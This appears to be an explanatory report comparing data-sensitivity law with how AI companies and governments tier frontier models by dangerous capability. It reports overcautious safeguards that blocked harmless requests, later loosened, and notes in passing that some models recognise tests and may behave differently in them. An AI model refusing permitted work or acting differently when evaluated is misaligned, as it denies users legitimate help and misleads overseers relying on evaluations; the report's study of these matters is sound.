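HIPAA has gaps because its coverage depends on who holds the data. In *Focusing Privacy Law*, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm (2025) points to the watches and wristbands sold by Apple, Google, Fitbit and Garmin, to apps that record moods or menstrual cycles, and to the brokers that buy and resell the data these products collect. Most of these businesses have no HIPAA duties. A fertility app might be providing healthcare, but it generally doesn't send the insurance transactions that would make it a covered entity.

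In a 2019 *BMJ* study, Quinn Grundy and colleagues traced where such data go. They ran 24 popular Android apps about medicines with invented user profiles and recorded each app's normal network traffic. Then they changed one personal detail at a time and looked for changes in what the app sent out. Nineteen of the 24 apps shared user data, and 55 organisations received or processed them. The researchers chose highly rated apps, so the proportion might differ among obscure ones.

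GoodRx, a US company that offers discounts on prescription drugs, is the best-known case. In February 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that GoodRx had for years passed details of users' medicines and conditions to Facebook, Google and other companies after promising not to. The FTC also alleged that in 2019 GoodRx compiled lists of people who had bought particular drugs, such as heart and blood pressure medicines, and uploaded their contact details to Facebook to show them health-related advertisements.

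HIPAA didn't apply to GoodRx's coupon business, so the FTC used its general power against unfair and deceptive practices. It also used a 2009 rule, never previously enforced, that requires sellers of personal health records to tell customers about breaches. The FTC counted deliberate sharing without permission as a breach. GoodRx admitted no wrongdoing, paid $1.5 million and agreed to stop sharing health data for advertising. Its revenue the year before was more than $700 million. A company that had openly disclosed the same practices would have been harder to pursue, because much of the case was that GoodRx had broken its promises. The FTC also has few people for such work. Ohm cites a 2023 count of 40 to 45 employees in its privacy division.

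Some states have passed laws to fill the gap. Washington's My Health My Data Act applies to health data regardless of who holds it, and generally forbids businesses to collect, share or sell it without consent. The act also covers health information that a company infers from other records, and people can sue to enforce it. Nevada passed a similar law without the right to sue. Coverage now depends partly on where the user is, so an app may owe duties to a user in Seattle that it doesn't owe to one in Idaho.

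### Putting names back on anonymous records

In the late 1990s Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student at MIT, bought the voter roll of Cambridge, Massachusetts, for $20. She compared it with hospital data on state employees that Massachusetts had released without names. Only one voter matched the birth date, sex and zip code of the governor, William Weld, which let her identify his medical records. Sweeney later estimated that these three facts would single out 87% of Americans. Philippe Golle recalculated the figure in 2006 and got 63%.

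HIPAA's list of eighteen identifiers came later and would have blocked this attack, which needed full birth dates and zip codes. Tests on records that meet the HIPAA standard have had mixed results. In 2011 Peter Kwok and Deborah Lafky reported that a team working for the US health department had tried to match about 15,000 hospital records to commercial marketing data and correctly identified two patients. In 2017 Sweeney and colleagues took data from a study of pollution in Californian homes, reduced them to what HIPAA allows, and still correctly named about a quarter of the participants in one test.

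The two attackers had different outside information. Marketing lists reveal little about who has been in hospital, whereas the pollution data described houses, and property records are public. The list of identifiers is weak because it is the same in both cases, so a clerk can follow it perfectly and still release a file that is safe in one setting but lets people be easily re-identified in another.

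Luc Rocher, Julien Hendrickx and Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye tested a different defence in 2019. Organisations often release only a sample of their records, so an attacker who finds a match can't be sure that somebody outside the sample doesn't fit equally well. Rocher and colleagues trained a statistical model to estimate from the sample how common each combination of traits is. If a combination has probability *p* in a population of *n* people, the chance that nobody else shares it with a given person is

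(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1)

If someone in a country of 330 million has a combination of traits with a probability of one in 100 million, there is only about a 4% chance that no one else shares it. A few more traits might lower the probability to one in 10 billion, which would raise that chance to about 97%. Under the model, fifteen demographic attributes would correctly identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset.

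The 99.98% figure applies only when the attacker knows all fifteen attributes, which include details such as full date of birth that HIPAA's list removes. The result is strong evidence that sampling does little to protect detailed records, but it doesn't show that 99.98% of patients are identifiable in data that follow the HIPAA list.

### Acting on a trait without naming it

A company may not need to identify a sensitive fact explicitly. In 2013 Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel trained a model on the Facebook "likes" of more than 58,000 US volunteers. Given one gay man and one heterosexual man, it could tell which was which 88% of the time. Given a Black user and a white user, it was right 95% of the time. Fewer than 5% of the gay users had liked explicitly gay pages, so hiding those pages would have protected almost nobody. Telling two people apart is easier than finding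 a small minority in a whole population, but an advertiser can still use predictions that are sometimes wrong.

Solow-Niederman (2022) argues in *Information Privacy and the Inference Economy* that machine learning makes it impossible for people to anticipate which of their data need protection. That undermines any law that relies on their consent. Someone who agrees to share a music playlist can't consider that it might be used to predict her health if nobody has told her this is possible.

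In 2016, ProPublica reporters bought a housing-related advertisement on Facebook and excluded users with an "affinity" for African Americans, Asian Americans or Hispanic people. Facebook maintained that affinity was not the same as race. But US housing law prohibits discriminatory advertising whatever data the advertiser uses, so the label offered little legal protection. In 2022, Facebook's parent company settled with the Justice Department and agreed to change how it delivers housing advertisements.

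### Contractors who misreported their security

Defence contractors report their compliance with SP 800-171 as a score. They start at 110 and subtract five, three or one points for each requirement they haven't met, so the worst possible score is −203. In January 2021 MORSECORP, a contractor in Massachusetts, reported a score of 104. In July 2022 a consultant it had hired told it that the correct score was −142. According to the Justice Department, MORSECORP didn't update its report until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. It paid $4.6 million to settle in 2025.

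The department brought the case under the False Claims Act. The act lets the government recover money from those who knowingly overcharge or deceive it, and whistleblowers receive a share. The rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million in 2022 to settle allegations that it had misrepresented its cybersecurity, and the former employee who brought the suit received $2.61 million. Pennsylvania State University paid $1.25 million in 2024 to settle similar allegations.

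These cases were settled without a court finding, and the government usually learns of such cases from insiders, so they can't show how many contractors misreport. But they show that a score can be wrong by more than 200 points for over two years without the Pentagon noticing. No one disputed which information counted as CUI. The contractors had agreed to protect it, and the government relied on their word that they were doing so. The government has relied more heavily on contractors' word since outside assessments were suspended in July 2026.

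### Should the law classify data at all?

Daniel Solove, a law professor at George Washington University, calls sensitive-data categories a dead end in *Data Is What Data Does* (2024). He argues that no coherent theory explains which data belong on the lists and that many categories have borders too blurry to be useful. Ordinary data can also stand in for protected data. Many laws therefore cover any data that allows a sensitive inference, but machine learning can draw such inferences from most personal data, so nearly everything becomes sensitive and most organisations are already breaking the law.

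Solove concludes that lawmakers have made a conceptual mistake, because the nature of a piece of data doesn't determine the harm. A home address is harmless on a parcel, but in 1989 a stalker used one from motor vehicle records to find and murder the actress Rebecca Schaeffer. Addresses are not on Article 9's list. Solove would make protections proportionate to the harm and risk of collecting, using or transferring data, whatever the type of data.

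Ohm (2015) defends the categories in *Sensitive Information*, which surveyed dozens of laws and concluded that the data they call sensitive is connected to harms to individuals. To decide what else belongs, Ohm proposed borrowing threat modelling from computer security, which means working out who might misuse the data and how. On that test, the existing lists are incomplete, and lawmakers should add location data and some metadata, such as records of who called whom.

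Categories also help people know their duties in advance. Illinois's biometric privacy law covers face geometry and fingerprints, so a company can look in its database and know that it needs written consent. Under a law about identifying people, it would first have to decide whether its use counts as identification. Ohm acknowledges the drawback that the Illinois law also reaches companies that use faceprints for other purposes. One lawsuit concerned an app that turns users' photographs into cartoon-like avatars.

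The legal economist Louis Kaplow explained in a 1992 article, *Rules versus Standards*, when such a bargain is worthwhile. Precise rules cost more to write than general standards but less to apply. Suppose the rule costs *F* more to write, saves *c* each time someone applies it, and causes extra errors that cost *e* each time. After *N* uses it is the better choice if

*N* × (*c* − *e*) > *F*

A hospital handles thousands of records a day, so saving even a little effort on each one soon justifies the work of writing a detailed rule. But if the harm from errors (*e*) exceeds the effort saved (*c*) per record, using the rule more often makes things worse. Solove thinks inference has made the errors too harmful, while Ohm thinks better drafting can limit them.

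Ohm's proposed drafting treats inference the way many laws treat identity. Under those laws, data that don't name a person still count as personal if someone can readily identify the person from them. Solove has helped develop that approach in earlier work. Ohm would similarly always cover a diagnosis, and would cover a shopping history when a company uses it to reveal one. A theoretical inference would not be enough. Regulators or standards bodies could publish lists of the inferences that have become practical, so that small companies wouldn't have to follow the research themselves.

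This is narrower than the EU court's approach, under which Meta's intentions didn't matter. It also concedes a lot to Solove, because whether the shopping history is covered would depend on what the company does with it. Solove still calls sensitive data "ultimately unworkable", and cites Washington's health law as one that recognises inferences. The disagreement is now mainly about whether data should first be sorted by category.

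Ohm's distinction between a law's scope (what it covers) and its substance (what it then requires) seems more useful here. Ohm thinks much of Solove's complaint is really about how onerous GDPR's duties become once data count as sensitive. A law that covers too many shop receipts does far less damage if it imposes a modest duty, such as a ban on using them to infer illness, than if it requires the shop to get explicit consent from every customer.

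### What better enforcement could fix

The False Claims Act cases would not have arisen if every contractor had reported its score honestly, and most of the missing CUI marks would be in place if staff had clear instructions and up-to-date software. These are failures of enforcement and administration, and dropping the categories would not fix them. Weak enforcement would probably be a bigger problem for a law based on how data is used, because an inspector can more easily find a diagnosis in a database than learn what the company did with it months earlier.

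Overclassification is harder to blame on categories, because officials choose the secrecy level by estimating harm, which is close to what Solove recommends. They still get it wrong in a quarter or more of the documents reviewers have sampled. Stronger penalties for needless secrecy might help, but anyone who must predict damage and is blamed only for predicting too little has a reason to err on the high side.

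Perfect compliance with HIPAA would not have protected GoodRx's customers, because the law did not cover the company. The design flaw was in whom the law covered, not in having a category for health data. Washington State used the same kind of category and extended it to other holders. HIPAA's list of eighteen identifiers is also a design problem, and regulators could revise it or require a test against the outside data an attacker is likely to have.

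Inference poses a different problem because the sensitivity of data can depend on how it is used. A receipt for gluten-free bread can be trivial in a shop's till but suggest a health condition when an advertiser's model analyses it, so no definition of health data will classify it correctly in both places. Solove's criticism therefore holds here even if every company obeys the law. US housing law addressed Facebook's affinity labels by prohibiting their discriminatory use, and Ohm also favours laws against harmful uses, alongside the categories.

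## How do AI companies place models in capability levels?

AI companies place a model by estimating how much harm it could help someone do, much as officials do when they classify government secrets. Three leading developers have published their methods in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026). Each company picks a few kinds of catastrophe, sets capability thresholds for them and commits to safeguards for models that reach a threshold.

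| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment |
| Levels | One threshold for each hazard | High and Critical | Critical capability levels, with an earlier alert threshold |
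| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by a Safety Advisory Group | An internal governance body |

### The three frameworks in late 2026

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, set out a series of rising AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with required protections, and Anthropic promised to pause development if it couldn't put them in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic now uses labels such as "ASL-3" only to describe protections it already has. It found a fixed list of controls for future models "overly rigid", and asks instead for a strong argument that the risk is contained. It commits itself to a narrower set of measures than it recommends for the whole industry, because it doesn't want to bind itself to steps its competitors might skip.

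A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for known chemical or biological weapons if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain them and use them to catastrophic effect. Anthropic promises to maintain at least its ASL-3 protections for such a model. These include classifiers (AI filters that block dangerous requests and answers), checks on users who want exemptions, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and security against theft of the model's weights. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision. They need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, only if their case relies heavily on the risk that other companies' models pose anyway.

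OpenAI has two capability tiers for each hazard. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines a High capability as one that could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm" and a Critical capability as one that could open "unprecedented new pathways". OpenAI doesn't release a model with a High capability until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and a model with a Critical capability needs safeguards even during development.

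The same capability level can require different protections in different risk areas. According to the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a model rated High for biology needs both tighter security and safeguards against misuse by customers, while one rated High for self-improvement needs only the tighter security. A model reaches High for self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. The protections required for a "High" model therefore vary more than the basic protections for a "Secret" document, which are much the same whether it concerns submarines or diplomacy.

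Google DeepMind's critical capability levels are the points at which a model could pose severe risk without further protection. In the September 2025 version, a model reached the first level for CBRN weapons if it gave people with low to medium resources enough help to add to expected harm on a severe scale. The company runs "early warning evaluations" designed to raise an alert before a model reaches a level (Google DeepMind, 2024). After an alert, the company makes a plan to secure the model's weights and prevent misuse. Before broad release, an internal body must approve a safety case, a documented argument that the risk is acceptable, according to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*. In April 2026, the company also added "tracked capability levels" in some domains (Google DeepMind, 2025).

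New laws have led some companies to adopt a second set of tiers. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to show how it meets Californian and EU requirements. The framework has risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control. A year earlier, OpenAI had decided to handle persuasion outside its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic has a similar compliance document alongside its policy.

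### How Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5.1

In September 2026, Anthropic released one model in two versions with different safeguards. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.1, while only vetted users get Claude Mythos 5.1, which blocks less. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes how the company placed the model relative to two thresholds, CB-1 for known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for novel ones.

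A model reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that novel weapons require. The policy describes a hypothetical team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs that would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The weapons could do at least as much damage as COVID-19.

Anthropic ran many of the tests on an earlier copy of the model trained without refusals, because a model that refuses dangerous questions scores badly even if it knows the answers. It ran the automated CB-2 tests on the final model.

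| Automated test | Threshold | Mark for a notable result | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two long tasks on acquiring a virus | CB-1 | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | CB-1 | Experts' average of 0.221 | 0.58 |
| Designing DNA that evades screening by gene synthesis companies | CB-1 | All five criteria for all ten pathogens | All five for one pathogen |
| Predicting how well RNA sequences work, and designing better ones | CB-2 | Better than 75% of 57 human participants | Passed on both parts |
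| Predicting which altered virus shells will assemble | CB-2 | Better than a specialised protein model | Passed |

Anthropic then had experts in weapons defence and biology work through catastrophic scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). None of the experts gave it a 4, and the biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it a 0.

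In another exercise, five biologists with PhDs each worked with a specialist in using AI. They had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an engineered fungus. Two of the teams had experts in plant disease and three had general microbiologists, yet the graders couldn't reliably tell the two groups' plans apart. Seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model. These results are evidence for CB-2 because they suggest the model partly made up for missing expertise.

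Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 was below CB-2. The model rarely had original ideas, went along with poor plans until someone challenged them, and sometimes misstated what published studies had found. Some of its figures for yields and doses were guesses. A user needed expertise to catch these mistakes, so a team without a specialist would often have left them uncorrected. Anthropic found it hard to be certain about CB-1 but "conservatively" treated the model as having crossed that threshold.

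Anthropic therefore applied the ASL-3 protections to the model. It also kept the wider restrictions it had introduced with Mythos 5 in June on dual-use biology, meaning research that could serve both medicine and weapons. The policy's safeguard for CB-2 is likewise to extend ASL-3 protections to more uses, so the model had protections close to those of the higher tier even though it wasn't classified there.

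Mythos 5.1 exceeded Anthropic's cutoffs on both automated CB-2 tests, so the decision to place it below the CB-2 threshold depended on what the human reviewers had seen. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent assessment of the public evidence, makes the same point. Anthropic reasonably treats passing the automated tests as necessary but not sufficient for reaching the threshold, but it hasn't published what result would be sufficient.

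The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) raised the same problem in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* when Anthropic placed Mythos 5.2 below CB-2 in November. He agreed with the decision but wanted to know what higher number would have changed it. In one exercise, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in the time available without the model, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Without a rule for combining such results, two careful companies could interpret them differently.

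### Why a score is not a measure of harm

The CB-1 threshold describes people making and using a weapon. Companies cannot test this directly by having novices attempt it, so evaluators test smaller parts of the work, such as answering a virology question or planning an experiment.

A model's scores on individual steps may not show how much it helps someone complete the whole task. Suppose building a weapon takes ten steps and a novice has a 50% chance of succeeding at each. The chance of completing all ten is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. If a model raises the chance at every step to 80%, the overall chance becomes 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. But if the model helps with only the first nine steps, and the tenth is delicate laboratory work at which the novice has a 5% chance, the overall chance is 0.8⁹ × 0.05, or about 0.7%. The model would get the same score in both cases on a written test that covers only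 the first nine steps.

A trial in a real laboratory comes closer to testing what the threshold describes. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of whether AI models from mid-2025 helped novices carry out virology procedures. The trial found no statistically significant improvement overall, but it did find signs of help on individual steps. So many participants in both groups failed to complete the work that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The models are also now out of date. Trials like this are slow and expensive, and researchers can't ethically run them on the most dangerous procedures.

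Anthropic has doubts about some of its own tests. The DNA test's automatic grading can reject designs that might work and accept designs that would never produce a functioning virus, and the company plans to drop it. In a test of whether the model could run a manipulative influence campaign, a version without safeguards scored in the range for a higher tier of Anthropic's compliance framework. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because models were already scoring near the top and the people being manipulated were simulated.

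Tests can also miss danger. They have time limits and cover selected skills, whereas a model that makes research generally more productive could help a weapons programme in ways nobody thought to test. And Anthropic suspects that the copy it used for red teaming, the exercises in which people try to get dangerous help, was somewhat weaker in judgement than the model it released. (Some models also recognise tests and may behave differently in them.)

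The threshold for automated AI research shows that a numerical definition doesn't remove the problem. One way to cross it is for AI to plausibly double the rate of progress. In Anthropic's example, developers normally achieve a threefold increase in computing power and a threefold improvement in algorithms over some period, which makes 3 × 3 = 9-fold progress. Doubling the rate means fitting two such periods into one, for 9 × 9 = 81-fold progress.

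It is hard to know how fast progress would have been without AI. METR, which also tests models for AI companies, estimated in November 2026 that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz, who reports the figures, thinks Anthropic should have treated Mythos 5.2 as crossing the threshold. But the wording Anthropic adopted in July requires overall progress to accelerate, in addition to research being much faster than it would be without AI. METR's estimate and Anthropic's decision can therefore both be correct, though readers might expect "double the rate" to mean faster research.

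In February, Anthropic (2026) had already acknowledged that ruling out that a model had reached its earlier threshold for AI research required judgements "more subjective than we would like". By then, its models had beaten the best human scores on many of the automated research tasks, so Anthropic could no longer use those tasks to measure how far a model was from replacing researchers.

### When a company cannot rule a capability out

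Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Tests had clearly shown that earlier models were below the threshold for ASL-3 protections, but Claude Opus 4's knowledge of biological weapons meant that tests could no longer clearly show this. In May 2025, Anthropic applied the ASL-3 protections to Opus 4 without concluding that the model needed them. This was the first time it had raised a model's protections because of doubt, and it has treated its more capable models the same way since.

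OpenAI faced a similar decision in 2026 about Critical, the highest capability level in its framework. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a Critical model even during development, before any customer can use it. However, when OpenAI published the framework in 2025, it had not specified what those safeguards would be.

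AI companies presume danger when they are unsure of a model's level, whereas Executive Order 13526 requires officials who are unsure about a government secret to choose the lower level or not classify it at all. The order's rule counters officials' habit of classifying too much. AI companies make money by releasing models, so a presumption of danger pushes them towards caution.

The size of the possible harm matters too. Suppose safeguards on an AI model would cost its users $100 million in lost work, while a model with a dangerous capability would cause $100 billion in expected damage without them. If the safeguards prevented all of that damage, they would be worthwhile if there were more than a 0.1% chance that the model had the capability. If releasing a diplomatic cable could do $1 million of damage, and keeping it secret would cost $500,000 in delays and poorer decisions, secrecy would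 be worthwhile only if the chance of damage were more than 50%.

AI companies' caution burdens lawful users. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic admitted that Fable 5's safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, and said they triggered in under 5% of sessions. Two months later, according to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Apparently, most of the earlier biology blocks were unnecessary.

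Under the secrecy rule, officials will sometimes leave damaging information exposed, and they cannot recall a document that a foreign government has already copied. An AI company can loosen a filter later, as Anthropic did, but it cannot undo the harm if someone has already used the model to make a weapon. That favours starting with strict safeguards. But if tests can never again rule out a capability, a company that follows this reasoning will never remove the safeguards.

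Anthropic doesn't always assign the higher level when in doubt. It was unsure about CB-1 and applied that threshold's safeguards. It was also somewhat unsure about CB-2, but declined to assign the higher level and widened the safeguards anyway. The executive order gives officials a written instruction for doubtful cases, while Anthropic's policy leaves the choice to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Users may not notice the difference if the safeguards are similar, but outsiders can't predict from the policy how the company will treat the next uncertain result.

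### Different ratings for comparable models

Marshall and colleagues collected the biological ratings of four models that were at or near the frontier in the first half of 2026.

| Model | Company's rating | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Could plausibly help with known weapons; below CB-2 | Protections equivalent to ASL-3 |
| GPT-5.5 | High | Safeguards for a High model |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Below the critical capability level, but at the alert threshold | Precautionary safeguards |
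| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Below the critical capability level | Precautionary safeguards |

Google DeepMind's ratings look lower than its rivals', possibly for several reasons. Its models came out some months before the other two and may have been less capable. The company may also require more evidence before declaring that a model has reached a level, since its alert threshold already prompts protective measures. The definitions also differ, with one based on harm "at severe scale" from people with moderate resources and another on significant help for someone with a science degree. All four models received extra protection, so the companies disagreed more about which level the models had reached than about whether they needed safeguards.

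The gap is wider for cyberattacks. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High. Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, so Mythos 5.1 has no cyber level, even though Anthropic considers it the strongest model for cyber work that the company had released by then. Anthropic still tests for these skills and blocks many dangerous requests. But anyone comparing only the two companies' levels would see a warning about GPT-5.5 and none about Mythos 5.1.

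A law that attached duties to these ratings would therefore favour companies with higher thresholds, because their models would reach them later. Differences in safeguards also create a security problem. Marshall and colleagues point out that someone refused by one model can ask another, or gather parts of an answer from several. To compare models' behaviour directly, they wrote 542 biology questions. When a general user asks them, any company's model should refuse 398 and answer the other 144. The questions provide a shared measure of safeguards, but they don't measure how dangerous each model would be without them.

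### Who checks the companies' grades?

All three companies have a financial interest in the levels they assign, because a higher level can delay a release, annoy customers and require expensive security. The defence contractor MORSECORP, which also graded itself, reported a security score that was 246 points too high. AI companies also choose most of their own tests and decide what the results mean. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of the company's own leaders. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomed the April update but found that the new governance section was "thin" and that the company still relied on its internal judgement.

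Outside organisations contribute evidence from testing, but Anthropic decides each model's capability level. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics graded both automated CB-2 tests for Anthropic, using unpublished sequences that the model could not have memorised. METR examined Mythos 5.1's ability to automate AI research and agreed that the risk was low.

Anthropic has also promised some outside review of its Risk Reports, which assess all its models together every three to six months. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, see a nearly complete version and publish their criticisms. However, a review is compulsory only if both the public version omits information that outside researchers would need and Anthropic itself has concluded that a model crossed the threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic wrongly places a model below that threshold, it doesn't have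 to get the review that might have caught the mistake. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can close this gap by requesting a review at any time. A separate third-party check, about once a year, covers only whether Anthropic followed its procedures.

Other researchers work from what the companies publish. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* assessed how transparent and verifiable Anthropic's reporting was compared with OpenAI's and Google's, but it didn't test the models. Such reviewers can find weak reasoning, but they can't examine evidence that a company withholds. For example, Anthropic removed many of its internal measures of research acceleration from the public version of its *Risk Report* (2026), and those measures are part of its case that no model has crossed the threshold.

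## How do governments decide which AI models get stricter oversight?

Governments use four main criteria. The European Union sorts AI systems by what people use them for, and separately singles out the models that took the most computing power to train. US states combine training compute with the size of the company. The US federal government tests what a model can do, but only in hacking, and it keeps the threshold secret.

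The tests can give different results for the same model. Two hypothetical models, Wren and Osprey, have developers that each earn $200 million a year. Wren took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and Osprey took 2 × 10²⁶, nearly seven times as many.

### Europe's classes of use

As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act bans eight uses of AI, including building face-recognition databases from photographs scraped off the internet, and reading employees' emotions at work except for medical or safety reasons.

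High-risk systems are the tier below banned ones. A developer may sell a high-risk system if it meets a long set of duties, including managing risks, checking the quality of its data, keeping technical records and designing the system so that a person can oversee it. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that already needs outside safety certification, like a medical device or a lift, or because its purpose is on a list covering eight areas, such as education, employment, policing and border control. For most purposes on that list, the developer checks its own compliance.

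A third class carries transparency duties. A chatbot's developer must make sure people know they are talking to a machine, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is one. Most other uses have no special duties.

Wren could therefore fall into several classes at once. A music service that uses it to suggest songs has few obligations, while a company that builds it into software for ranking job applicants is selling a high-risk system. If the software also interviews applicants by chat, the transparency duty applies too. Transparency is more of a category than a tier, because it can apply whether or not a system is high-risk.

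Solove advised regulating harmful uses of data, whatever its type, and this part of the Act takes nearly the same approach to AI. The approach works well for harms tied to a recognisable use, such as unfair hiring, but badly for a general-purpose model that could help with a nerve agent, because no one seeking that help will declare it as the intended purpose. The European Commission's first draft, in 2021, had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added them during the negotiations, after ChatGPT had made such models popular.

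### A presumption based on compute

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning roughly that they are capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The legal test is whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Since that is hard to measure, the law presumes it for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) cites a count by the research group Epoch AI in which GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first publicly disclosed model to reach that threshold.

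Compute appeals to lawmakers because it is "easy to count and hard to fake", as Rijo puts it. The EU has two tiers of general-purpose model. The Commission's guidelines treat a model that generates text, images or video as general-purpose once its compute reaches 10²³ operations, a much lower threshold than the one for the upper tier. Developers in the lower tier must document their models, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. Those in the upper tier must also test for dangerous behaviour, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

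A developer whose model crosses the upper line must notify the Commission within two weeks. That period can start before training ends if the developer already knows the model will cross. With the notification, the developer may argue that its model is an exception and does not pose systemic risk. Wren's developer might show that its training run was wasteful and that the model performs far below the leading models. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model stays in the upper tier. The developer can ask for a reassessment once six months have passed since the Commission designated the model.

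The Commission can also designate a model that falls below 10²⁵. An annex to the Act lists what it should consider:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the compute used in training;
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or images;
- results on benchmarks, including how autonomously the model can work;
- its reach among businesses, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users in the EU;
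- the number of registered end users.

The last two criteria measure how widely a model is used rather than what it can do. A model of modest ability could cause widespread harm if thousands of companies build on it and it fails in all of them at once. Because the criteria include both capability and exposure, a model could enter the upper tier by becoming popular, without any change to its weights.

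Wren exceeds the compute threshold by a factor of three and Osprey by a factor of twenty. The presumption applies regardless of the developers' revenue, and both models carry the same duties. The EU's rule is less crude than a threshold alone because compute is only a screen, and the Commission can correct the result in either direction. But corrections take time and expertise, and a developer has little reason to point out that its small model is unusually dangerous.

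### Three states add company size

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and Rijo notes that later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. A developer that uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations for the original training run and 2 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning reaches 1.1 × 10²⁶, so its model qualifies even though neither stage alone exceeds the threshold.

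The law then divides the developers of these models by revenue. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous year.

In California, SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish basic information about a new model when releasing it, report critical safety incidents to the state, and not make false statements about catastrophic risks. Developers generally have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Large developers must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law's fines of up to $1 million per violation apply only to large developers, so it does little to enforce the duties of the lower tier.

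In effect, California's SB 53 uses compute and revenue to decide which companies must have a system like Anthropic's or OpenAI's, and lets each company decide what its levels mean. The companies' frameworks must explain how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and the law allows those thresholds to have several tiers. Ziosi (2026) calls this approach "trust but verify". Companies hold most of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, but gives public bodies some power to check their work. The aim is partly to gather evidence for later laws.

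New York's RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026, uses the same thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical incident, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026), describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

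Wren is below the compute threshold in California and New York. Osprey's compute is twice the threshold, so its developer must meet California's basic duties, but with $200 million in revenue, the developer does not have to publish a safety framework in either state. Illinois's audit requirement also applies to large developers, and a company of that size is unlikely to count as one.

If a company with $400 million in revenue bought Osprey's developer, their revenues would be counted together and the developer would face California's full duties the next year, even though the model had not changed. Protection under HIPAA also depends on who holds the data, so a heart-rate reading can gain or lose protection as it passes between a hospital and an app. A revenue test spares young companies the cost of lawyers and safety staff, and large companies usually have more users who could be harmed.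 But the hazard of a model that can design a pathogen doesn't depend on its owner's revenue, and a small company may have weaker security.

### A classified test of hacking ability

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, contains no compute figure or revenue test. It gave officials 60 days to complete two tasks (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026).

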